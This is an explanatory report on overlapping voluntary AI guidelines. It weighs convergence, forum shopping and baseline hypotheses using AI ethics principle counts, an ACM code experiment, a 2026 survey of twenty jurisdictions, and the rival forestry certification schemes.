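# Overlapping Voluntary AI Guidelines and Compliance: Evidence from Nine Cases

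## What voluntary AI guidelines are and how their number could matter

Voluntary AI guidelines are principles, codes of conduct, technical standards, company policies and public commitments that describe how people should develop or use artificial intelligence, but that no government enforces directly. Governments write many of them, and companies, professional associations, scientific journals, standards bodies and charities write the rest. Almost all date from after 2015, and many address the same conduct, so a company, a lawyer or a researcher often falls under several at once. Researchers disagree about whether this overlap makes people more or less likely to follow the guidelines. This matters because, in much of AI, voluntary guidelines address conduct that no statute covers yet, and legislators sometimes borrow from them later.

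### One company, four texts

Google falls under at least four sets of voluntary AI guidelines. One is its own AI principles, an internal code. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites them as an example of norms that a company writes to steer its employees and tell the public what to expect. The OECD, which has 38 member countries, issued its AI Principles in 2019 for everyone who develops or deploys AI.

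Two more texts came out in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that hosts conferences, published the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a September meeting between King Charles III and AI leaders in Scotland. Their goal, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), is AI that "serves human dignity and benefits societies".

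The two 2026 texts share a broad aim, the safe development of AI, and neither is legally binding. They differ in what signatories have to do. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers in the accord: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. All four concern how a company checks its own models. The ten Dumfries principles are broader. According to the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), they include, for example, protecting the environment, which none of the accord's layers covers. The demands also differ in how easy they are to check. An outsider can find out whether an audit took place, but would struggle to tell whether a product serves human dignity.

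It can be unclear whether a company has signed a set of guidelines. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories of the Dumfries principles. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, describes the principles as drawn up with the companies, which is a weaker tie.

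### Soft law, hard law, and what it means to follow a guideline

A voluntary guideline is any soft-law text on AI. Lawyers use "soft law" for rules or recommendations that set expectations of conduct but that no government enforces directly. Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties, which are legally binding and carry penalties. Voluntary guidelines include the safety frameworks in which frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, state how they will assess and limit severe risks.

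The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, prefer a sliding scale from the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal. They report that many legal scholars instead draw a plain line between binding and non-binding texts, and that some deny that "soft law" is law at all. On the scale, an agreement is harder the more it has of three properties: obligation (the parties are legally bound), precision (the rules leave little room for interpretation) and delegation (the parties give a third party the power to interpret and apply the rules). An agreement that is weak in any of these is softer, so a binding treaty with vague contents is partly soft. The White House accord has no legal obligation, since its sponsors call it only "morally binding". It does have a little delegation, because its use of independent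 auditors is a form of third-party verification, in which someone outside an organisation checks its compliance.

People often confuse three ways a guideline can succeed. Adoption is signing, endorsing or publishing it, whatever happens afterwards. Compliance is conduct that matches the guideline, shown by evidence other than the signature. Effect is any of that conduct that would not have happened without the guideline.

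Suppose a code requires an outside audit of every model a company releases. One signatory has hired auditors for years and continues to do so after signing. It complies, but the code has had no effect on it. Another signatory had never allowed outside audits, but after signing it lets auditors examine two of its five models. It does not comply, yet the code has changed its behaviour considerably. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala drew the same distinction for treaties, in a passage that Shaffer and Pollack quote. In his terms, compliance means only that behaviour matches a rule, while calling a rule effective means claiming that it caused something.

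### Three hypotheses

The convergence hypothesis is that as voluntary guidelines multiply, they come to require the same things, in wording or in action. If it holds, each new guideline should share more of its required actions with the older ones, and a company that satisfies one should already satisfy most of the next. Shared vocabulary is poor evidence of this, because two guidelines can both contain the word "transparency" when only one of them requires something specific, such as a published test report.

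Forum shopping means choosing whichever available code or rule-maker suits the chooser best. The hypothesis is that organisations gather at the weakest code, and that stricter codes then lose members or their owners loosen them to keep members. Such loosening is a form of regulatory competition, in which rule-makers adjust their rules to attract or keep those they govern. Regulatory competition can also raise standards. The hypothesis fails if strict codes keep their members despite laxer rivals. Applying it to AI needs some care because a company can join several codes, as Google did with both of the 2026 texts. A company that signs every code can still shop by complying only with the easiest, so forum shopping cannot be detected from signatures alone.

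A baseline is a definition, duty or practice from a voluntary guideline that later binding law takes over. If guidelines serve as baselines, statutes would be likely to reuse their wording or name them. One form of this is the safe harbour, a provision that protects those who followed a named standard from liability. But an industry may also write a code to prevent legislation. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video game publishers, who created a rating system to avoid government interference. Observers differ on whether the White House accord will lead to legislation or take its place. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes it as a sign that the United States will stay with self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also sees a path toward a self-regulation standard, with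 some questions unanswered. The Free Press Journal, however, reports that the accord leaves scope for future federal legislation.

The hypotheses are compatible. Forum shopping can produce convergence if every code weakens to match the laxest, so a finding that texts have converged means little without knowing how strict they are. Legislators may also find a baseline easier to adopt when the codes already agree.

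### Why anyone chooses soft law

The theory behind these hypotheses comes mostly from the study of agreements between states. Abbott and Snidal argue that hard law makes promises credible, because breaking them has worse consequences, and provides courts or panels to interpret and enforce the rules. It is also slow to negotiate, hard to revise and intrusive. Soft law is easier to agree on, adapts more easily when facts are uncertain, and is open to companies and associations as well as governments. Parties may also promise more when they need not fear a lawsuit. Abbott and Snidal therefore expect soft law where there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, the subject is politically charged, or the burdens would fall unevenly, and all four conditions apply to AI.

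Andrew Guzman, a legal scholar whom Shaffer and Pollack discuss, offers a less flattering explanation. He argues that states choose soft law because breaking it later does less damage to their reputations. If this is also true of companies, a voluntary code would appeal most to those least sure they will keep it, and high adoption would go together with low compliance.

Abbott and Snidal argue that soft law is sometimes a "way station to harder legalization" and often preferable for its own sake. One of the three pathways to cooperation they describe leads from a non-binding instrument to binding commitments. This is the baseline hypothesis as originally applied to states. Applying it to companies changes the argument somewhat, because a company has no sovereignty to protect, though it has comparable reasons to avoid duties that a court could enforce.

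### Codes that help each other and codes that compete

Most of this literature treats hard and soft law either as alternatives or as complements, where soft law prepares the ground for a treaty or fills in its details. Shaffer and Pollack added a third relationship, antagonism, in which states and other actors write new rules to undermine existing ones. One option they list, creating new soft law to counter existing soft law, is the closest match to rival AI codes.

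Their explanation depends on the kind of disagreement. Much writing on cooperation uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides gain from restraint but each gains more by secretly breaking the deal. The remedy there is monitoring and punishment. Shaffer and Pollack argue that the harder problem is often a different game, the battle of the sexes. For example, two companies might both want a common test for their models because customers want comparable results. Company A already uses test X and company B uses test Y. If both adopt X, A gains 2 and B gains 1. If both adopt Y, the gains are reversed, and if they use different tests, neither gains anything. Once they share a test, neither has a reason to abandon it, so no policing is needed. They disagree only about which test to choose, and the more powerful company tends to get its way.

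The political scientist James Fearon has argued that real negotiations usually involve both problems, because the parties first bargain over terms and then have to enforce them. They bargain harder over rules that will bind for a long time, because a loss lasts longer. Soft law makes bargaining easier but leaves enforcement weak. By the same reasoning, a party that dislikes the terms of a voluntary code can easily write another, which would help explain why there are so many.

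Codes written this way form what Raustiala and the political scientist David Victor call a regime complex, meaning several partly overlapping institutions in one field with no agreed ranking. Shaffer and Pollack identify three consequences. Negotiators take account of what neighbouring bodies have already decided. States go forum shopping, choosing a venue by its membership, its voting rules, or whether it can settle disputes. And some states create inconsistency on purpose, using one body's rules to shift the meaning of another's. Shaffer and Pollack expect rules to be used in complementary ways where powerful states agree, and antagonistically where they disagree about who should bear the burdens. This suggests, roughly, that AI codes will converge where the big companies and governments want much the same thing, and that rival texts will appear where a requirement would burden some of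 them far more than others.

### Trading up

The best-known argument that forum shopping need not lead to weaker rules is about trade. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel collected cases in which liberal trade policies strengthened health and environmental standards, contrary to the common assumption that free trade would erode them as producers moved to wherever the rules were loosest. He called this the California effect, after the state whose strict environmental rules other states later adopted. Exporters who want to sell in a large, strict market have to meet its rules, and then have less reason to resist similar rules at home. In a review of *Trading Up*, Mitchell points out that theory alone cannot settle whether trade strengthens or weakens standards, because two political effects work in opposite directions.

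A strict jurisdiction can refuse a product at its border, but a voluntary code needs another source of leverage. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives the example of leading journals, which require stem cell researchers to show that they followed agreed standards. Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that ignore a guideline, and courts can hold a company liable for harm caused by departing from an established industry practice. Vogel's argument suggests that organisations will adopt the strict code where a gatekeeper of this kind insists on it, but where no gatekeeper exists, little stops them from settling for the weakest code.

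### Experiment or noise

Marchant also argues for having many codes. Technology moves faster than legislation, which is known as the pacing problem. He recalls discussions about nanotechnology some 15 years earlier in which some people insisted that only hard law would be enough. When he wrote in 2021, the United States still had no statute specific to nanotechnology. Soft law allows people to try a rule, see whether it works and drop it if it does not. On this view, several overlapping codes are trials running at the same time.

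People can learn from an experiment only if they can see its results, however, and Marchant's own evidence suggests that many AI guidelines don't provide them. He and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez examined 634 AI soft-law programmes and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they would deliver what they promised. Marchant also concedes that guidelines work better when every company has its own reason to follow them, and that some AI guidelines, such as a rule against deploying ways to manipulate people, would cut into profits.

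Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, take the opposite view of this abundance. They write that companies do not know which principles and standards to comply with, or which firms to hire to check their compliance. Anyone drafting a new code also faces a dilemma: a distinct text may improve on existing ones but adds to the confusion, while a copy keeps things simple but entrenches existing flaws. They recommend making rules deliberately consistent, which would also make it harder for multinational companies to shop for the most convenient regulator. They cite earlier policy literature for the claim that companies are confused, so it is best treated as plausible but in need of measurement. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and fewer, more uniform rules would suit Google, among other companies.

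Evidence from international law gives the noise view some support. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) examined disputes over issues including the use of force in humanitarian intervention, and concluded that soft-law pronouncements had obscured basic legal norms rather than clarified them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* takes a more relaxed position, arguing that incompatible rules are "not a failure" and that companies should learn to navigate them. That argument concerns the rules of the EU, China and the American states, many of them binding, and it applies only loosely to voluntary codes, because a company has to deal with both of two conflicting statutes but may drop one or both of two conflicting codes.

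### Separating number from voluntariness

Most studies of voluntary rules measure whether organisations follow them. Some also estimate what a voluntary code achieves compared with no code, but very few estimate what further codes add to the first. If C(n) is the share of organisations that follow a practice when n codes require it, the effect of the first code is C(1) − C(0), and the effect of adding more codes is C(n) − C(1) for any n above one.

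A hypothetical example shows how easily the effect of having a code can be confused with the effect of adding more. Suppose 40 per cent of companies would audit their models with no code, 55 per cent under one code, and 50 per cent under three. A survey of companies under three codes would find 50 per cent compliance. A study comparing this with the years before any code would find a gain of ten percentage points and attribute it to the codes. Both findings would be accurate, but neither would show that the two extra codes reduced compliance by five points.

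In real data, the effect of the number of codes is hard to separate from other influences. Codes tend to multiply in fields under public pressure, and that pressure changes behaviour on its own. A new code rarely duplicates an old one exactly, so the number of codes and the strictness of their contents change together. Organisations also choose which codes to join, and those that join the most may be the largest or the most exposed to criticism. Among the 2026 texts, Microsoft backs the Dumfries principles but did not sign the White House accord, while Google is party to both. Comparing the two would not isolate the effect of joining a second code, because they differ in many other ways and there are too few companies to average those differences out. Better evidence could come from fields where a rival code appeared at a known date, after researchers had begun to measure conduct.

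For that reason two of the nine cases come from outside AI, from forestry and the chemical industry, which have longer records of measurement. The same five questions apply to all nine:

1. Which codes overlap, and do they cover the same organisations and the same conduct?
2. Did their texts converge, and if so, in wording only or in the actions they require?
3. Did anyone choose the easier code, whether by joining it or by complying with it alone?
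4. What compliance did researchers measure, and does any of the evidence separate the effect of the number of codes from the effect of having a voluntary code at all?
5. What did binding law take over, and can the borrowing be traced to a particular text?

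## The wave of AI ethics principles, 2016 to 2023

Between 2016 and 2023, companies, ministries, professional societies and campaign groups published hundreds of general statements on how to develop and use AI ethically. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, collected 200 such documents and found that 129 came out between 2017 and 2019, including 61 in 2018. They tentatively link the surge to events that put AI in the news: a 2016 investigation into racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and two events in 2018, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over personal data and the death of a person hit by a self-driving Uber car.

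AI ethics documents overlap heavily in whom they address. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 of them. Twenty-four address the issuer's own members or staff, as when a company lists principles for its engineers, 27 address several groups, and 13 name no audience. The 84 include two IBM texts, a statement of principles and a guide for designers, as well as the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an association to which IBM belonged along with Amazon, Apple and Google. Any of the documents with several audiences might also apply to IBM.

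### Why the counts differ

Researchers have counted from 21 to 634 AI guidelines. The totals differ mostly because researchers chose to count different things.

To get a broad sample of ethical guidance on AI, Jobin and colleagues began with four web pages that listed AI principles, which gave them 27 documents. They then checked the first 200 results of each of six Google searches, which added 28, and found 17 more through the references in those documents. They found another 12 during the analysis, up to 23 April 2019. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI or a closely related concept in its title or description, and express a moral preference for a definite course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

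Two smaller studies looked for prominent documents. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center chose 36, partly so that they would fit side by side in one chart. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the 200-document review, reports that Fjeld's team left out texts on robotics and data science, texts without recommendations, and texts about a single application such as facial recognition. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) included only guidelines from the previous five years that covered the field broadly and mattered in international debate. He dropped most company policies but kept those of Google, Microsoft, IBM and DeepMind because the media had made them well known. His 2019 preprint compares 21 guidelines, but *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace*, an article on Australian workplace safety, puts the number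 in the published version at 22.

Corrêa and colleagues objected to choosing documents by popularity, arguing that a study of worldwide opinion should include as many viewpoints as possible. They merged two existing inventories, 167 documents from the organisation AlgorithmWatch and 90 from the Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles project. After removing duplicates, they searched the web in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish for more. They included texts on robotics, data science and software development, along with practical tools and some legal texts. Their 200 documents come from 37 countries.

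Gutierrez and Marchant's total is the largest, at 634 programmes. Their inclusion rules, set out in *Soft law 2.0*, were much looser. A text had to be soft law, deal with the governance or management of AI methods or applications, and have appeared by the end of 2019. It did not need to state any ethical principle. In *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by Brookings, they report that the most common theme was education and the displacement of labour, which is as much an economic policy issue as an ethical one. They date about 90 per cent of the programmes to 2017 to 2019.

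Timing explains only a small part of the gap between 84 and 634. Ninety per cent of 634 over three years is about 190 programmes a year, so the eight months between the two cut-off dates would account for roughly 130 of the extra 550. Even double that pace would account for fewer than half. The rest must come from the wider definition and a more thorough search. Any count of AI guidelines therefore depends on both. The narrower counts are more useful to a company that wants to know which texts contain moral demands on it, though they miss documents in most of the world's languages.

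### How far the texts agree

Jobin and colleagues grouped the contents of their 84 documents under eleven principles. Transparency appears in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appears in only 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. The researchers describe an emerging convergence on the five most common principles, though no principle appears in all 84 documents.

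Their figures suggest that two documents share, on average, only about one more principle than they would by chance. The average document names 5.3 of the eleven principles. The chance that two documents drawn at random both name transparency is 73/84 × 72/83, or about 75 per cent, and adding up the corresponding chances for all eleven principles gives an average of 3.3 shared principles per pair. If each document had chosen its principles at random, a pair would share about 2.5. The comparison is crude because the researchers drew up the eleven headings after reading the documents.

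The choice of sample also affects how much agreement appears. Privacy is a good test because all four content analyses counted it.

| Study | Documents | How the researchers chose them | Share that include privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Prominent documents specifically about AI | 97% |
| Hagendorff | 21 | Guidelines that mattered in international debate | 81% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | As many as they could find in five languages | 69% |
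| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Broad search for ethical guidance in five languages | 56% |

The samples of prominent documents show the most agreement, which may be because the writers of well-known guidelines read the same earlier texts. Some copied openly. For example, the G20 group of large economies modelled its AI recommendation on the OECD's principles, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), a study of 13 texts from international bodies. Agreement between texts that share a source is weak evidence that two groups reached the same view independently.

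Guidelines agree least on demands that would require someone to spend money or give up control. Hagendorff counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, except when the whole guideline was a short list. By that measure, privacy, accountability and fairness each appear in 17 of his 21 guidelines. Certification of AI products appears in four, protection for whistleblowers in two, and the hidden costs of AI, such as energy use and poorly paid data labelling, in one. He observes that the most common issues are those for which engineers already have technical fixes. Several companies, for example, offer software that detects bias in a model.

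In the sample of 200, government bodies most often call for transparency (89.5 per cent of their documents), companies for reliability (87.5 per cent) and civil society groups for fairness (88.2 per cent). One would expect differences like these from Shaffer and Pollack's argument about rival rules.

### One word, different actions

Jobin and colleagues grouped eight terms under transparency, including explainability, disclosure and communication, so a document could count towards the 73 by containing any one of them. The documents also differ on what an organisation has to disclose, which may be the source code, the data, the system's limitations, who is responsible for the system, or how much money went into it.

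Corrêa and colleagues quote three definitions that would place very different duties on, for example, a bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans. The framework of the Chinese internet company Tencent would have the bank give customers enough information about the system's purpose, function, limitations and impact, and explain decisions "when appropriate", which leaves the bank to judge when that is. Under the consultancy PwC's much more demanding guide, people should be able to examine the model and the data behind it, see the reasoning for each decision, and receive explanations suited to their role, whether they are regulators, data scientists or consumers. Tieto, a Finnish technology company, requires systems that can be explained and can also explain themselves.

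The Tencent, PwC and Tieto texts all count as support for transparency, but they define it differently. A bank that sent every applicant a standard notice about its AI would go a good way towards meeting Tencent's definition. It would do little to meet PwC's, because outsiders could not inspect the model and rejected applicants would not learn why they were turned down. A notice written by staff would also fall short of Tieto's, which requires the system itself to provide the explanation.

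The meaning of fairness also varies. The Internet Society, a non-profit, links it to AI that provides social and economic opportunities for everyone. New Zealand's AI Forum defines it as AI that does not unjustly harm people. The bank could satisfy the forum's definition by making sure that its system treated comparable applicants alike. The Internet Society's definition might also require it to lend to people whom banks have traditionally turned away.

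Some principles conflict. Jobin and colleagues point out that developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, while privacy principles give individuals more control over whether anyone may use their data. Few documents explain which principle should take priority. Issuers also disagree about how to achieve transparency, in line with their interests. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly propose audits, which give outsiders access to a company's work, while companies mostly propose technical solutions, which usually leave the company in charge.

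The convergence hypothesis holds for the headings but mostly fails for the required actions, so an organisation that has carried out one set of principles cannot assume it has carried out another with the same headings.

### Mechanisms on paper

Only about 30 per cent of the 634 programmes mention a mechanism for enforcing or implementing their principles. Gutierrez and Marchant classified these mechanisms by whether they rely on people and resources inside the organisation or on third parties, and by whether they are tools or roles. Tools include committees, indicators and internal procedures, while roles give particular people the job of using those tools. For example, an ethics committee of the company's own staff would be an internal tool, and an outside auditor would fill an external role.

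The nearest figure from Corrêa and colleagues is far lower, at 2 per cent. Four of their 200 documents contain practical implementations, meaning tools such as a self-assessment questionnaire or an algorithm that reduces bias. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. A company that announces an ethics board has mentioned a mechanism, but it has not given its engineers anything to work with. Similarly, only two of the 21 guidelines in Hagendorff's table contain any notes on technical implementation.

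The 200 documents also rarely have legal force. Ninety-eight per cent propose non-binding guidance and 4.5 per cent propose binding rules, with a few proposing both. Governments can write binding rules, but only 18.7 per cent of the government documents propose them.

The figures show how often an outsider could find out whether a programme complies, but they do not measure compliance itself. A programme with no published mechanism may still have conscientious staff, and one with a committee may ignore its advice.

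Hagendorff tried to go further by comparing the guidelines with the industry practice he could observe. He credits researchers with progress on techniques that protect privacy, but adds that the AI boom depends on collecting personal data on a huge scale. On diversity in the field, which six of the guidelines he reviewed discuss, he notes that men hold about 80 per cent of professorships at leading universities. He concludes that guidelines mostly do not affect decisions. His examples support a weaker conclusion, that practice falls well short of the principles. Without earlier figures or a comparison group, they cannot show what practice would have been like without the guidelines.

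### An experiment with one code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran an experiment with a comparison group in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, updated its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. The code covers computing in general, so the experiment applies to AI principles only by analogy.

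The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it, and could open the full text in a separate tab.

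Everyone then answered the same 11 questions in random order. Each question described a dilemma and offered two courses of action, plus "unsure". The researchers took most of the dilemmas from discussions on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and from news stories. One was based on a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber. In it, a developer could download company data to a personal hard drive to work at home, or stay late at the office.

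The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 questions between those who had seen the code and those who had not, among either students or professionals. They tracked whether students opened the code or spent at least thirty seconds on the project description, and excluding the two who did neither did not change the results. In the hard-drive case, 84 per cent of professionals in both groups chose to stay late.

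That case was so easy that a code could hardly have improved the answers. On a question about collecting user data, 31 per cent of professionals with the code and 39 per cent without it chose the first option. Among students the figures were 28 and 44 per cent. In groups this small, either chance or a modest real effect could easily produce gaps of that size. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a test of this kind would reliably detect only a gap of about 25 percentage points or more. McNamara and colleagues warn that a larger sample might give significant results. The experiment cannot support a claim as strong as Hagendorff's, that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero".

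The experiment has other limits. The control group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics, which is a harder test than comparing it with no mention of ethics. At least 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that the ACM had a code. The experiment recorded what participants said they would do, not what they did at work. It tested only one code, so it does not show the effect of adding a second.

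The researchers suggest that stories with known consequences may influence developers more than a list of rules. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. None of them said they would build software that evaded a test, and students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing to do so. But the students who recalled the scandal may already have been more interested in ethics.

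The experiment was a conceptual replication, meaning it tested the same idea as an earlier study but with different participants and materials. The earlier study, published by Margaret Anne Cleek and Sherry Lynn Leonard in 1998, tested business students and also found no significant effect. Research on codes outside computing is mixed. McNamara and colleagues list six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two with no significant effect. No replication with developers of AI systems appears to have followed, even though many AI codes have come out since 2018.

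### Ethics washing and ethics shopping

Critics have accused the writers of AI principles of two kinds of bad faith. Ethics washing means publishing principles to look responsible, or to persuade legislators that no law is needed, without changing one's conduct. Ethics shopping, the forum shopping hypothesis applied to ethics, means picking from the many available principles those that already fit one's conduct. The scholar Ben Wagner paired the two terms in his 2018 chapter *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Jobin and colleagues cite the chapter for the concern that companies use high-level principles to avoid regulation altogether.

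Hagendorff extends the charge of ethics washing, arguing that companies that write their own guidelines suggest to legislators that science and industry can govern themselves, and discourage efforts to create binding law. They can also calm public criticism while continuing the criticised practice. His example is the Partnership on AI, whose members can point to their membership whenever someone calls for legislation.

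The contents of the codes are the strongest evidence of shopping. The lists that Microsoft, Google, IBM and DeepMind wrote for themselves each cover six of the issues in Hagendorff's table, and Microsoft's is only 75 words long. OpenAI's charter covers four. Guidelines by scientific groups cover 10.5 on average. Hagendorff gives an average of 9.1 for industry guidelines, but this falls to 6.8 without two very long documents from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association. Companies could write short codes of their own, so they did not need to leave a strict code for a lenient one.

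Short codes do not prove bad faith, however. A six-principle code that a company applies may do more good than a hundred-page code that it ignores, and a company that wrote a short code may also have accepted longer ones. To show that companies shopped by complying only with the easiest text, researchers would have to compare a company's conduct with each code that applies to it. None of the five counts includes this comparison.

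Ethics washing also leaves much of the wave unexplained. The public sector created 36 per cent of the 634 programmes, and a government that wanted to avoid regulating would not need a code as an excuse. If companies hoped to prevent legislation, they had limited success. By one count that Corrêa and colleagues cite, AI-related bills rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021, though there is no way to observe whether there would have been more without the guidelines. Companies have also sometimes given up business over ethical objections. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI project, after its employees protested. Hagendorff acknowledges this but adds that fear for a company's reputation may explain such decisions just as well as conscience does.

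A milder criticism is that ethical principles are not enough to govern the AI industry, whatever the motives behind them. Corrêa and colleagues note that critics have long argued this, and cite Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) among others. The reply is that principles were a first step, and Jobin and colleagues close their review by calling for a move from writing principles to putting them into practice. Hagendorff himself cites one possible measure, a proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues that every training dataset come with a standard datasheet recording its purpose, contents and method of collection. An outsider can ask to see a datasheet, unlike a general commitment to fairness.

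Some later events fit this reply. According to *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, a review of how such principles developed, governments concentrated on stating principles until around 2020, then wrote detailed guidelines for applying them and encouraged companies to use them. The European Union, whose expert group had published ethics guidelines in 2019, proposed a binding AI law in 2021.

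The order of events does not show that the principles caused the laws, since legislators may have responded to the same scandals that prompted the principles. Fjeld and colleagues recommended tracking how guidelines relate to what courts, parliaments and administrative bodies later decide. None of the content analyses did this, so their figures cannot show whether the principles served as baselines, which would require comparing particular guidelines with particular statutes.

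### Twenty jurisdictions in 2026

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, working paper, August 2026) examines what governments have put in place since the wave of principles. It covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models, which excludes the United States and China. The study looked for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, and included statutes, strategies and guidance.

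Their method avoids two weaknesses of the earlier counts. They recorded individual provisions, so a heading with nothing under it did not count. They also recorded when a jurisdiction had no rule on a subject, whereas counts of principles usually record only what is present. They looked for provisions on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

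Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these areas. Eleven have at least one provision in each of the four, but only five have more than one in each. Only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Schwab and colleagues summarise the pattern as convergence on form and divergence on force. The 22 per cent is not comparable with the 4.5 per cent of Corrêa's documents that proposed binding rules, because Schwab and colleagues set out to include laws and counted provisions instead of documents.

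The gap between shared vocabulary and specific duties has carried over into this newer material. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy papers, where precision has the least legal effect. Prohibitions cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait for misuse before they can act. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models have the power to act on what they find.

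Weak or uneven rules also let companies choose among them without leaving any market. Schwab and colleagues discuss an argument by a writer named Christoph that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, with full risk assessments where the law requires them and minimal disclosure elsewhere. Building the model is the expensive part and is already done, so keeping two standards of documentation costs little. A binding duty to evaluate the model itself would make this harder, but none of the jurisdictions studied outside the EU imposes one on the developer.

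## Competing certificates for sustainable forestry

Forest owners have been able to choose between rival voluntary standards since the 1990s, and researchers have used satellite images and land records to check what happened to the trees afterwards. An owner who wants to sell wood as sustainable pays an outside firm to inspect the forest against a published standard. If the forest passes, the owner can label the wood, which may raise its price or allow sales to retailers that refuse unlabelled timber. Several organisations write these standards, which cover much the same conduct, including clear-cutting, logging near streams and the treatment of workers.

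### How the Forest Stewardship Council acquired rivals

After governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, leading environmental groups turned to certification labels, as Cashore, Auld and colleagues recount in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (2007). In 1993 environmental groups, businesses and social activists founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Its ten international principles cover matters such as workers' rights, indigenous peoples' rights and forest monitoring, and more than two dozen countries have added national indicators. The council leaves inspections to accredited firms, so a forest owner can choose an auditor as well as a label. The firm audits the forest before certifying it and then every year of the certificate's five-year life.

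The American timber industry responded with its own code. According to *Comparing certification standards in the U.S*, a guide on the website of Georgia's state forestry agency, the American Forest and Paper Association, a trade body, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as a code of conduct for its members. SFI then gradually adopted FSC's outward features. In 2002 it moved to an independent board and added third-party audits and a product label. The Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), an international umbrella body for national schemes, endorsed SFI in 2005, and SFI separated fully from the trade association in 2007.

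### Choosing the certifier

The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole set out the standard model of forum shopping, the practice of choosing the rule-maker that suits one best, in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In the model, a sponsor, such as an author, a company issuing securities or the backer of a technical standard, wants other people to adopt something whose worth they cannot easily judge. The sponsor can seek approval from any of several certifiers, which differ in how much weight they give to the sponsor's interests and how much to the users'. A friendly certifier approves nearly everything, so its approval persuades fewer people than that of a tougher certifier.

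In the model, the sponsor goes to the friendliest certifier whose approval will still convince users. A sponsor with a strong product can choose a friendly certifier because users need little convincing, but one with a weak product has to accept a tougher certifier and make concessions, such as licensing its patents cheaply.

Suppose, for example, that a forest owner has a 50 per cent chance of passing the audit for a strict label, which would add 8 dollars to the price of a cubic metre of wood. The owner has a 90 per cent chance of getting a lenient label, which would add 3 dollars. The strict label is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 dollars on average and the lenient one 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the owner applies for the strict label. If buyers cannot tell the labels apart and pay 5 dollars extra for either, the strict label is worth 2.50 on average and the lenient one 4.50, so the owner applies for the lenient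 label instead.

Reputation has a similar effect even when buyers understand the labels. If buyers trust this owner and would pay 7 dollars extra for its wood under the lenient label, that label is worth 6.30 dollars, more than the strict one. So a well-regarded owner with a lenient label may not be hiding anything.

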